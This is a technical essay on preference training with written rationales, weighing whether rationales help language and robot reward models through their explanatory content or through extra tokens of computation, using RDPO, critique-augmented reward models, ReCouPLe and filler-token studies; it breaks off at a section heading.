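# Do preference rationales help because of what they say, or because they add computation?

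## How rationales enter preference training, and what they could add

Preference training is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using comparisons rather than correct answers. The data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A person or another model makes the choice, and most datasets record only the choice. Some research groups now add a rationale to each pair, a short text stating why the chosen response is better. (A text that assesses a single response is usually called a critique.) These groups report better models, or equally good models from less data.

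It is clearer that this works than why it works. A rationale contains an explanation, but it also adds a few dozen tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and a model could benefit from those extra tokens without using the explanation.

### From a pair to a loss

*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes rationales for a question about which organs secrete hormones that help keep the body in balance. In a simplified version, the chosen response is "The kidneys", and the rejected one is a paragraph that names the kidneys and then describes their other functions. The rationale is that the chosen response answers the question directly, while the rejected one adds unrequested detail.

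Most methods turn such a pair into arithmetic with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The probability that $y_w$ wins is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

If the short kidney answer scores 2 and the long one scores 1, the formula gives the short one a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

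A scalar reward model reads a prompt and one response and outputs a number $r$, with no text. Training lowers $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$ over all pairs. For the kidney pair, this loss is now 0.31. It would be 0.69 if the two responses had equal scores.

A generative reward model reads the prompt and both responses together (call all of that $s$), usually writes some text $z$ of $T$ tokens, and then writes a verdict $v$, "A" or "B". Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, write its probability as a product:

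$$P(z, v \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t \mid s, z_{<t}) \cdot P(v \mid s, z).$$

The computation needed for a judgment therefore grows with $T$. The two types partly overlap. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists models that write a critique and then output a number.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues devised, trains the responding model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The older route fits a reward model first and then pushes the responding model $\pi_\theta$ towards high reward, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ holds it near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, its own earlier version. The best model under that objective satisfies

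$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends on } x \text{ alone}.$$

Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the last term cancels, since both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

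At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives the chosen response a probability of 50%. If training then raises the log-probability of the short kidney answer by 2 and lowers that of the long one by 3, with $\beta = 0.1$, the probability rises to $\sigma(0.5)$, about 62%.

Two measures of success, win rate and sample efficiency, come up constantly. Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Just and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge on 512 test prompts, asked it three times with the responses in shuffled order, and reported error bars under 3%. They told it to pick the response that is "more helpful, harmless, and concise", so a model can raise its win rate simply by writing less. Sample efficiency is how few preference pairs a method needs to reach a given performance. In the same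 experiments, a DPO model levelled off at a win rate of about 60% against its starting model with 9,000 pairs, and the version with rationales reached that rate with 3,000.

### Three places for a rationale

The first option is to make the rationale a training target. Rationale-DPO (RDPO), the method behind that 3,000-pair result, adds the term $\gamma \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)$ to the quantity that DPO maximizes, with $\gamma$ setting its weight. For the kidney pair, the model receives the question, both answers and a request to explain why the short one is preferred, and training raises the probability of each word in the rationale. If the question and answers take 200 tokens and the rationale 60, training gains roughly one more pass over 260 tokens, 60 of them targets. When a user later asks about hormones, the model answers with no extra text or computation, so any improvement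 must come from changes to its weights.

A reward model can also read a rationale as input. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) prompted a separate language model, the critic, to critique each response on its own, without a label. The critic might write that "The kidneys" is correct and direct but names no hormone, and that most of the long paragraph is beside the point. The reward model then scored each response with its critique attached. It was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on $r(x, y_w{:}c_w) - r(x, y_l{:}c_l)$ minus a margin that depended on how clear the human preference was. This loss doesn't reward predicting the critique's words, so the critique gives the reward model more tokens to read but no new training targets.

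The reward model also needs these critiques at test time, and Ye and colleagues had the same critic write them for the test set. This adds compute at inference for both writing the critiques and reading them. Writing can take much more, since one of the critics, Command R+, has 103 billion parameters, while the reward models have 7 or 35 billion. Their best-known figure, that one pair with a good critique is worth about 40 ordinary pairs, doesn't include the critic's compute. It also comes from their strongest critic, GPT-4 Turbo, whose critiques made 5,000 pairs more effective than 200,000 pairs without critiques. With Command R+'s critiques, 5,000 pairs were equivalent to about 90,000 ordinary pairs, or 18 for each pair with a critique.

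In the remaining arrangement the reward model writes the rationale itself before it judges. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, give the loss for a pair with label $l$ as

$$-\big[\log \pi_\phi(z \mid s) + \log \pi_\phi(l \mid s, z)\big].$$

The first term trains the model to write the rationale, and the second trains it to give the right verdict given that rationale. In the kidney example, the model would write that response A answers the question and response B is padded, then give the verdict "A". Here the 60 tokens are training targets, and the model has to generate similar ones for every pair it judges.

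Writing a critique also involves a different kind of computation from reading one. A model reading a critique processes all its tokens in parallel, while a model writing one runs its layers again for each token and feeds the result back in, so later steps can build on earlier ones. Some methods combine the two. *MM-RLHF* (2025) trains a model to write a critique and a scoring head to read it, with a separate loss for each. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trains the written reasoning only for how well it helps a scalar model fit the preference data.

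| Where the rationale enters | Extra computation in training | Extra computation in use |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | Another pass over the pair, with the rationale's tokens as targets | None |
| Input to the reward model | The critic's writing and the reward model's reading; no new targets | The same writing and reading for each response scored |
| Text written before the verdict | The rationale's tokens, as targets | The rationale's tokens, written one at a time |

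For a training target, "in use" in that column means when the responding model answers a user. For the other two, it means when the reward model judges, typically while another model is being trained.

A study outside preference training shows how the two accounts can be separated. *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration* (2026) compared three versions of a product recommender. The first learned from rationales and wrote them before recommending, the second learned from them but named only the product, and the third wrote them without having learned from any. The first version's top recommendation was correct most often, so training on rationales and writing them at inference each helped when combined with the other. But the study did not include a model without rationales at either stage, so it does not measure the effect of training alone, which is what matters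 for RDPO.

### What could produce a gain

The source that the word "rationale" suggests is a set of reasons specific to the pair. *GRAM-R²* offers a way to measure specificity. Wang and colleagues sample several candidate rationales for each labeled pair and keep the one with the highest value of

$$-\frac{\log \pi_\psi(z \mid s, l)}{\log \pi_\psi(z)},$$

which favours text that is probable given this pair and label and improbable on its own. A rationale about kidneys with log-probability −40 in context and −100 alone scores −0.4. A template such as "this response is clearer and more helpful", at −30 and −33, scores −0.91 and loses.

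A specific rationale can still be false. Just and colleagues print two rationales for the kidney question that support the same response but contradict each other, so at least one of them misdescribes the pair. According to the general rationale, which the simplified pair above follows, the chosen response is better because it is direct and the other has too much detail. According to the detailed one, the chosen response is better because it explains erythropoietin and renin, while the other fails to name any hormone.

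Rationales may also help because their text reveals the verdict. This risk is greatest when the writer knew the label, as in RDPO and *GRAM-R²*, where a model explains a choice already made. The effect depends on where the rationale enters training. In RDPO, the label is part of the context for the rationale, so learning to repeat it teaches the model almost nothing. But a reward model that reads label-informed text can learn to copy the answer and ignore the responses. Even a critic that hasn't seen the label can pass on its own opinion ("an excellent answer"), which the reward model may adopt without weighing the reasons.

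The theory offered for rationales does not always separate the two. In an appendix, Just and colleagues model the rationale as a binary variable that either supports a given response or does not. A rationale that always supports the right response supplies all the missing information about the preference, and one that is right half the time supplies none. On that model, the bare sentence "the first response is better" supplies as much information as either kidney rationale.

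When a large model writes critiques for a small one, the small one may benefit from the large one's knowledge, as it might from the large one's scores alone. Ye and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking Command R+ to score each response from 0 to 10, and treated the accuracy of those scores as a ceiling on what such knowledge transfer could achieve. On the reasoning part of their benchmark, Command R+ ranked only 6.7% of pairs correctly, while reward models built on base models and given its critiques reached 70% and 81%. But random guessing would get 50%. The most likely explanation is that the scores often tied and Ye and colleagues counted ties as failures, in which case 6.7% is a poor measure of what Command R+ knew and is not a ceiling. *RationalRewards* (2026), which studies judging generated images, makes a more suitable comparison with a model of the same size trained directly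 on the same teacher's output, with the same amount of data, but without the step that links rationales to known preferences.

Extra computation before the verdict can help only when rationales enter at the second or third place. There, the added tokens give the model more internal steps between reading the responses and judging them, which could in principle help whatever the tokens are. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated meaning from computation by training a model on blank sequences as long as the rationales they replaced. They used ordinary labeled tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment, where rationales had lowered accuracy in 11 of 18 cases. With the blanks, accuracy returned to the level of training on answers alone, so the harm in those tasks came from the meaning of the text rather than the extra tokens. The experiment does not show whether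 meaning also explains the gains from rationales, or whether the result holds for preference data.

The last candidate is more gradient signal, or regularization. A preference label gives the model one binary choice to learn from, while a 60-token rationale adds 60 tokens to predict, each of which adjusts the weights. Those adjustments may teach the model something general about language or evaluation, or may just regularize it by keeping it from fitting accidental patterns in the dataset. This source is available only when the model is trained to predict the rationale, as in RDPO and *GRAM-R²*, and not to a reward model that only reads critiques.

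Of all these, only the reasons about the pair are explanatory content; even a correct verdict is not. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training reward models with human critiques, makes this distinction in its instructions for splitting a critique into claims, under which text that gives only a verdict contains no claims. The instructions do count vague praise as a claim, which is a looser standard than the specificity score in *GRAM-R²*. The writer's knowledge counts only to the extent that it is expressed as reasons and a plain score could not have conveyed it. Computation and gradient signal don't count, since by definition they would still be there if the text meant nothing.

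We cannot tell from accuracy alone which source is responsible, because reward models are often right for poor reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared model critiques with human ones and found a correct verdict with a flawed critique at rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In one example, the model judged two accounts of the French Revolution accurate and preferred the better one for its structure, while the human critic preferred it because the other contained errors. The paper counts a critique as flawed when it differs from the human one, so a sound reason that the human left out would count against the model, and the true rates may be somewhat lower.

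### The controls

Each of the following controls takes away some sources and leaves others in place.

- A shuffled rationale is a real rationale moved to a different pair, which removes the reasons specific to the pair while keeping the length, style and vocabulary.
- Filler tokens are meaningless tokens such as dots or blanks, which remove everything the text could convey and leave the computation.
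- A verdict-only control is added text that names the better response without a reason, which removes the reasons and keeps the leaked verdict.
- Rationale-free chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes when training rewarded only its verdict (as in *CAMEL*), which removes the supervision by explanations and any knowledge that came with them.
- Matched compute means that both methods spend the same number of arithmetic operations in training, at inference or both, which removes extra computation as an advantage for either side.

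Shuffling rationales between pairs is the most common of these controls, and its results are the easiest to over-interpret. Besides lacking the relevant reasons, a rationale from another pair may favor the wrong response or describe things that appear in neither the prompt nor the responses. If a model does badly with shuffled rationales, the cause may be the missing reasons, the missing verdict, or false statements that a blank rationale would not contain.

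## The case that the explanation itself does the work

A preference label answers a yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit of information. If the Bradley-Terry formula gives the short kidney answer a 73% chance of winning, learning which response won yields 0.84 bits on average. Twelve thousand labels carry at most 1.5 kilobytes in total.

A label also doesn't show which feature decided the preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every training pair, the large box is red, the small one is blue, and the annotator prefers the large one. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly by using color. If it is then given a large blue box and a small red one, it may favor the wrong box. One sentence from the annotator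 giving size as the reason would have prevented this error.

Suppose that the same feature decides every preference and that 16 features are equally likely candidates. If they vary independently, each label rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so about four pairs are enough to find the deciding feature. With a rationale that names it, one pair is enough. But if two features always go together, as size and color do above, no number of labels will separate them, while a single rationale still can. If the argument is right, rationales should speed up learning in ordinary data and, in confounded data, lead to correct learning that labels alone would never produce.

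Preferences about text are ambiguous in the same way. Just and colleagues point out that an annotator may choose a long response in one pair because it is comprehensive and a short one in the next because it is concise. Length, like color, can also be a confound. In UltraFeedback, one of their two datasets, chosen responses average 1,305 characters and rejected ones 1,124.

But the writer of the rationale has to know $F$. The mutual information $I(F;R \mid S,L)$ is the number of bits that the rationale reveals about the deciding feature to someone who already knows the pair and the label. If a language model writes the rationale from the pair and the label alone, it is zero. The model can still contribute general knowledge of why people prefer some responses to others, which may be useful in training, but it is guessing about this particular choice. The two contradictory kidney rationales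 are examples of such guesses.

### The RDPO loss

RDPO relies on guesses of this kind. Just and colleagues derive it by asking for the probability of the preference and the rationale $z$ together, which splits into two factors:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l, z \mid x) = p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) \cdot p(z \mid x, y_w \succ y_l).$$

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a weight $\gamma$ on the second part gives the loss:

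$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)\big].$$

The second term is ordinary next-token training on the rationale. It uses no reference model and doesn't lower the probability of any rejected text. Setting $\gamma = 1$ would give exactly the joint probability above, but Just and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$ in their main experiments.

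That weight has more effect than its value suggests. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO term multiplies the log-probability of each response by $\beta/2$, or 0.05 if $\beta = 0.1$. The rationale term multiplies the log-probability of the rationale by 2, which is 40 times as much. This ratio assumes that the code sums over the rationale's tokens, as the formula does. Averaging over 60 tokens would bring it below one. Just and colleagues tried six weights from 1 to 10 and found no clear trend in win rates, which would make sense if the rationale term already dominated at the lowest weight.

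Nothing in the loss connects the reason to the label. A rationale that cites conciseness doesn't change the DPO term, so the model can still fit the label with some other feature. The DPO and rationale terms affect each other only because they train the same weights. A model that has learned to explain why concise answers are better may also write more of them, but the one-bit argument doesn't guarantee this.

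### What RDPO gained

Just and colleagues took 12,000 training pairs and 512 test prompts from each of two datasets, Orca DPO Pairs and UltraFeedback. Their main model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It also wrote the rationales. They trained it for one pass on the chosen responses alone, then for one pass with DPO or RDPO.

On Orca, RDPO kept improving beyond the 3,000 pairs it needed to match DPO, and its win rate over the supervised model rose above 66%. The share of draws stayed stable, so the extra wins replaced losses. Just and colleagues also compared RDPO directly with DPO models trained on 11,000 Orca pairs or 12,000 UltraFeedback pairs. RDPO was already ahead with 1,000 pairs, and its win rate passed 60% on both datasets with more. Rationales also helped ORPO, a related method that needs no reference model. The version with rationales won 55%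 of comparisons, and the version without them won 43%.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. RDPO's win rate against DPO is 60% or more in the main comparison, but 57% in the test of different weights, with the same base model, dataset and $\gamma = 2$. A test of longer training gives 74% to 76% after one pass, on an unnamed base model. Sampling error with 512 prompts is only about two percentage points, so the tests probably used different models, amounts of data or DPO checkpoints.

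RDPO's responses were also much shorter, which helps with a judge told to favor concise answers. But RDPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 too, which reports both raw and length-adjusted win rates, so brevity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### General and detailed rationales

The most useful evidence on what the text contributes comes from two sets of rationales for the same Orca pairs. General rationales give a high-level reason, and detailed ones go into the specifics of the prompt and responses. The general kidney rationale has 46 words and the detailed one 88. Just and colleagues trained three base models on each kind at the six weights, with these win rates against DPO:

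| Base model | General rationales | Detailed rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 60–63% (mean 61.5%) | 60–66% (mean 62.7%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 55–62% (mean 57.0%) | 56–60% (mean 57.5%) |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 55–58% (mean 56.2%) | 48–51% (mean 50.0%) |

If the gain came from the number of tokens in training, detailed rationales should have done better everywhere. They made almost no difference to the two Mistral models, and on Zephyr they removed the gain. On Zephyr, general rationales beat detailed ones by 4 to 10 points at all six weights. Those six results share a base model, test prompts and rationales, so they are weaker evidence than six separate experiments, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that more text is better. They don't show whether writing tokens before a verdict helps a model judge, because an RDPO model writes no rationale when it answers.

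The result also casts some doubt on the view that specific reasons matter. General rationales did as well as detailed ones or better, even though a detailed rationale should identify the deciding feature more exactly. Just and colleagues suggest that general rationales are easier to learn and transfer because they repeat features such as clarity, conciseness and directness across many pairs. If so, the content matters because it teaches what makes responses good in general, not because it explains one choice.

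Detail can also add words without adding reasons. For a problem about the salaries of a show's characters, the detailed rationale repeats the calculation ($60,000 plus $225,000 makes $285,000) and never mentions the rejected response. The general one at least includes a criticism of the rejected response, that it contains unnecessary details. A small model that writes more also has more chances to make mistakes, and Just and colleagues attribute the Zephyr result to rationale quality. Generality, brevity and accuracy could each explain that result, and the experiment does not separate them.

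### Who writes the rationales

RDPO's benefit does not seem to come from passing on a stronger model's knowledge. Just and colleagues generated rationales for Orca with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3-Mini, which has only about 3 billion parameters, then trained the Mistral and Llama models on each set. Win rates against DPO were similar whichever model wrote the rationales, and slightly higher when a model trained on its own rationales.

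So the gain does not require a stronger teacher. But a model that writes its own rationales cannot see the annotator's reasons, and can draw only on the pair, the label and what it already knows. Training on these rationales might help the model use that knowledge when it answers. The rationales might also work as a regularizer, since a model's own text is close to what it would write anyway. Neither effect supplies the missing information about $F$ that makes the one-bit argument attractive.

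These experiments compare RDPO with supervised training, DPO, ORPO and versions of RDPO with altered rationales, but they include no verdict-only control and no control with filler text as long as the rationales. In July 2025, Just and colleagues revised the paper under the title *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment*. In the new abstract, they still claim faster convergence and better final performance, but they no longer claim less verbosity and hallucination, and they mention no additional baselines.

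### The generalization theorem

Just and colleagues also support their method with a theorem about generalization error, the average gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. The theorem compares a model with weights $\theta_R$, which predicts the label from the pair and the rationale, with a model with weights $\theta_0$, which sees only the pair. For $n$ training pairs and a constant $c$ that reflects how widely the loss varies, it gives the limits

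$$\text{with rationales: } \sqrt{\frac{2c^2}{n}\big(I(\theta_R;L) + \delta + \eta\big)}$$

$$\text{without: } \sqrt{\frac{2c^2}{n}\big(I(\theta_0;L) + I(\theta_0;S \mid L)\big)}.$$

The proof starts from the established result that the less information a model's weights retain about its particular training data, the smaller this gap must be. Without rationales, the weights retain information about the labels, plus an amount $I(\theta_0; S \mid L)$ about the prompts and responses once the labels are known. With rationales, the weights retain information about the labels, the rationales, and whatever else the model picks up from the prompts and responses. Just and colleagues assume that the last part is at most $\delta$. They cap the rationale part at $\eta$, an upper limit on $H(R \mid L)$, the average number of bits needed to specify the rationale once the label is known. If the two models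 retain similar amounts about the labels, rationales give a smaller limit on the gap whenever $\delta + \eta$ is less than $I(\theta_0; S \mid L)$.

But a smaller upper limit does not imply a smaller error. If the limits are 0.3 with rationales and 0.5 without, the actual errors could still be 0.25 with rationales and 0.1 without. The theorem also describes a model that reads the rationale when it makes its prediction, much like the reward models that Ye and colleagues trained to read critiques. An RDPO model answering a user is not given a rationale and does not predict a label.

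The assumption about $\eta$ is a bigger problem. Nobody who knows only which response won could guess that the rationale will mention erythropoietin. Even if only 12,000 rationales were possible, all equally likely, specifying one would take 13.6 bits. The label can account for at most one of those bits, so $H(R \mid L)$ would be at least 12.6 bits. The established result also counts information about the whole training set, so $n$ independent rationales can contribute up to $n$ times this amount, which cancels the division by $n$. The limit with rationales is then at least 2, which excludes nothing for a loss between 0 and 1.

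$\eta$ is close to zero only if the label almost completely determines the rationale. A rationale that just restates the label meets this condition perfectly, so it is ideal by the theorem's measure even though it gives no reason for the preference.

Just and colleagues use $\eta$ to explain why irrelevant rationales hurt, but this does not work either. Shuffling rationales among pairs leaves the collection of texts unchanged, so $H(R)$ stays the same. The label contains at most one bit of information about the rationale, and $H(R \mid L) = H(R) - I(R;L)$, so shuffling raises $H(R \mid L)$ by at most one bit, from 12.6 to 13.6 in the example. Yet RDPO models trained on shuffled rationales lose almost every comparison with those trained on the originals. Shuffling destroys a rationale's information about its own pair, and the limit has no term for that loss. Shuffling could increase $\delta$,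 because a model with useless rationales has to learn more from the responses, but Just and colleagues offer only a partial argument that $\delta$ is small to begin with.

Even a repaired theorem would concern only how well a model can predict $L$, which the training data already contains. The one-bit argument is about $F$, which does not appear in the theorem.

### Reasons as directions in ReCouPLe

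Hwang and colleagues' own method, ReCouPLe, follows the one-bit argument more closely. It trains reward models for simulated robots on pairs of trajectories, which are recordings of what a robot observed and did. The simulation supplies the true reason for each preference.

An encoder, the only part that training changes, turns a trajectory into a vector $\phi$. A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector $e$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. The reward is the inner product $\phi \cdot e$. ReCouPLe splits the trajectory vector into a part along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

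$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel, \qquad r = \phi_\parallel \cdot e + \phi_\perp \cdot e.$$

In a two-dimensional example, the reason "the cube is larger" is at $\psi = (1, 0)$ and the task is at $e = (0.8, 0.6)$. The preferred trajectory, in which the robot picks up the larger cube, is at $(2, 1)$, and the other is at $(1, 3)$. The reward along the reason is 1.6 for the preferred trajectory and 0.8 for the other, and the remainders are 0.6 and 1.8. The totals are 2.2 and 2.6, so the model currently favors the wrong trajectory.

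ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to the part of the reward along the reason. The difference of 0.8 gives the preferred trajectory a 69% chance of being chosen, and training increases that chance. In the stricter version, ReCouPLe-EC, a second loss pushes the squared difference between the remainders, here 1.44, towards zero. A looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, only encourages the difference along the reason to exceed the difference in the remainders. Both versions add a term that stops the part along the reason from becoming the whole reward. In RDPO, the model can learn to write the reason and still base its preference on something else, which ReCouPLe directly penalizes.

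The trained reward model takes only the trajectory and the task description as input, so it reads no extra tokens when it judges. It also never learns to predict the rationale's words. Its gains therefore cannot come from extra computation before a judgment or from learning to predict extra tokens.

Hwang and colleagues tested it with a red cube and a blue cube of different sizes. The robot should always handle the larger cube, which was red when the task was to pick or pull and blue when it was to place or push. They then swapped the colors and measured how often the reward model ranked the right trajectory higher. One baseline learned from labels alone. Another used the same reasons as ReCouPLe, but in an auxiliary loss, without splitting the reward.

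| Accuracy after the color swap | Labels only | Reasons in an auxiliary loss | ReCouPLe-EC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, trained on two tasks | 60.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Average of four tasks | 86.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Picking from images, two tasks | 16.7% | 29.0% | 70.7% |
| Average of four tasks, from images | 70.5% | 88.9% | 98.5% |

In the first two rows, the model received the cubes' sizes, colors and positions as numbers. With two tasks, adding the reasons through an auxiliary loss barely helped, while ReCouPLe scored 22 points higher than labels alone. With four tasks, labels alone did nearly as well as ReCouPLe, perhaps because the additional tasks gave more evidence that color was unreliable. ReCouPLe's gains were larger when the model received images instead. There, the baselines relied on color so heavily that they picked the wrong cube most of the time after training on two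 tasks.

When Hwang and colleagues increased the data from 200 to 2,000 labelled pairs per task, the baselines improved only slightly before levelling off, while ReCouPLe-EC reached 91.3% on picking. With reasons for only a quarter of the original 1,000 pairs per task, it still reached 78.3%. This matches the one-bit argument's prediction that, when data are confounded, a few reasons can remove an ambiguity that additional labels only repeat.

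In this experiment, the reason was "the cube is larger" for every pair, so it carried no information about any particular pair. Nothing in the loss requires the direction of its vector to represent size. If picking were the only task, the encoder could satisfy the loss completely by placing redness along that direction. It doesn't because the placing task uses the same direction, and there the larger cube is blue. An unrelated sentence attached to every pair might impose the same constraint, provided its vector had a similar relation to the task descriptions. Hwang and colleagues replaced the sentence with 16 paraphrases per task, including "smaller cube is not picked", and accuracy on picking rose from 82.0% to 86.7%. The exact wording is therefore unimportant, but all the paraphrases accurately explained the same choice.

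A second set of experiments used reasons that differed between pairs. The simulator calculated how much each component of the true reward, such as a firm grasp or avoiding a collision, favored the preferred trajectory. It then sampled a reason, choosing components with larger advantages more often. In one test, the preferred trajectories for pushing an object had a blue background and the others had a gray one, while the colors were reversed for pushing around a wall. When the backgrounds were swapped, accuracy on the two tasks was 37% and 23% with labels alone, and 79% and 90% with ReCouPLe-IC. On a task for which the models had seen no preference pairs, ReCouPLe-EC reached 66%, compared with 55% for both baselines.

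These varied reasons could give the model information about each pair. But the main experiments and ablations include no wrong, shuffled or meaningless reasons, and Hwang and colleagues list reliable rationales among the method's assumptions. Their ablations instead remove parts of the loss. For example, removing the penalty on the remainders lowered average accuracy after the color swap from 87.2% to 72.6% in the two-task cube experiment. This measures the effect of the constraint but doesn't isolate the effect of what the reasons mean. Shuffling the reasons among the pushing pairs would preserve the constraint and the reversed backgrounds, so any drop in accuracy would show how much depends on giving each pair its own reason.

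## The case that extra tokens before the verdict do the work

ReCouPLe's reward model judges without any added text. Most other reward models that use rationales read or write extra tokens before they judge, and those tokens add computation whatever they mean. If the computation is what helps, a row of dots the same length as the rationale should help too.

### Width and depth

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, turns each token into a vector and updates that vector once in every layer. Each update uses the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. The model then picks the next token using the last token's final vector. The number of layers and the number of tokens before the verdict therefore limit how much computation can go into the verdict.

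In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) call these limits depth and width. A model with $L$ layers that has read $K$ tokens computes $K$ vectors in each layer. If $M$ meaningless tokens are appended, it computes $K+M$, and the verdict can draw on all of them. But $L$ stays the same. In layer 10, the model can process a meaningless token using only what it had computed for earlier tokens by layer 9, so adding such tokens never makes a chain of dependent steps longer than $L$.

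Written reasoning removes that limit because each word the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer. Goyal and colleagues estimate that writing $M$ tokens gives a computational depth of roughly $M \cdot L$. Dots don't remove the limit, even when the model writes them itself, because a dot that was certain to come carries no result back to the bottom layer.

Take the kidney pair, with 200 tokens of question and answers, 60 tokens of added text, and a judge with 32 layers:

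| Before the verdict | Vectors per layer | Longest chain of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 200 | 32 |
| 60 dots | 260 | 32 |
| A 60-token rationale that the judge reads | 260 | 32 |
| A 60-token rationale that the judge writes | 260 | about 1,900 |

Extra width helps when a response makes five separate factual claims, because the judge could check each claim at a different position and then combine the results in the verdict. It helps much less with a long calculation in which every line depends on the one before, because the judge has to redo the steps in order.

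*Let's Think Dot by Dot*, by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), states the limit formally. Transformers that answer at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits of fixed depth whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Adding dots makes the circuit wider but no deeper, so the model stays within TC⁰ as long as the number of dots is bounded in the same way. A long enough chain of thought can let it solve problems outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Dots may still help a lot within TC⁰. For example, a problem about $n$ items with $k$ nested conditions of the form "there is an item such that" can in principle be solved with $n^k$ dots, one for each combination of items.

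Computation is hard to separate from meaning because written reasoning adds depth (sequential steps) only by recording intermediate results in its tokens. For example, a judge that writes "the total is $285,000" is storing a number it will need later. Replacing the text with dots removes this depth, so a test with dots measures only the value of width (parallel computation). Even if the dots don't help, the extra steps of written reasoning might still help.

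A recorded result also doesn't have to be an explanation a person could follow. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in abstract tokens, which aren't readable language but can still carry information. If a judge improved just as much with a trace like that, the benefit would come from computation, even though the tokens would not be filler.

### Early tests

The first tests on commercial models found no benefit from filler tokens. Pfau and colleagues report that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same on question-answering and mathematics benchmarks with filler tokens as when they answered directly. The tokens may not have helped because the models' training had not taught them to use them.

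Goyal and colleagues tried to teach models to use extra tokens from the start of training. They trained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters on ordinary web text, inserting a special pause token at random places until it made up a tenth of the data. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer. The larger model beat one trained without pauses on eight of the nine tasks. Its exact-match score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

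When the pauses appeared only in fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and covered about five tasks, and the GSM8K score fell. For reward models, this result matters most, because developers usually build them by fine-tuning a model that has never seen a pause token. Goyal and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining leaves a model biased towards quick computation.

Using pauses in pretraining but not afterwards clearly improved performance on only two tasks. Most of the benefit therefore came from the computation the model did over the pauses when it answered, not from better weights. On GSM8K, 10 pauses improved accuracy, but 50 brought it back to the ordinary model's level.

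Pfau and colleagues chose a problem that should need the extra width. In 3SUM, the model sees a list of number tuples and must say whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. If each tuple is a single digit, the list 3, 9, 8, 4 qualifies because 3, 9 and 8 add up to 20. A list of twelve items has 66 pairs. Each dot can add up one pair, and the next layer can check whether a third item brings the total to zero.

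A small four-layer transformer learned the first task on lists of six items with or without meaningless dots before the answer. On lists of twelve, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without them, which is close to guessing, even though the model without dots had five times as many passes over the data. On a second task, counting the pairs that sum to zero after the numbers are decoded, dots raised accuracy from 79% to 94%, while written steps reached 95%. For problems of this kind, meaningless tokens provided nearly all the benefit of a chain of thought.

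But the model learned this only under close supervision. Half of its training examples had the pair sums written out in place of the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, with lists of 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than when the model answered immediately. They also tried examples whose written steps depended on earlier results, as human reasoning usually does, and in eight of nine runs the model still failed to use the dots. Preference rationales look much more like those examples than like a table of pair sums, so training on them is unlikely to teach a judge to compute over blank tokens.

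### Filler tokens in recent models

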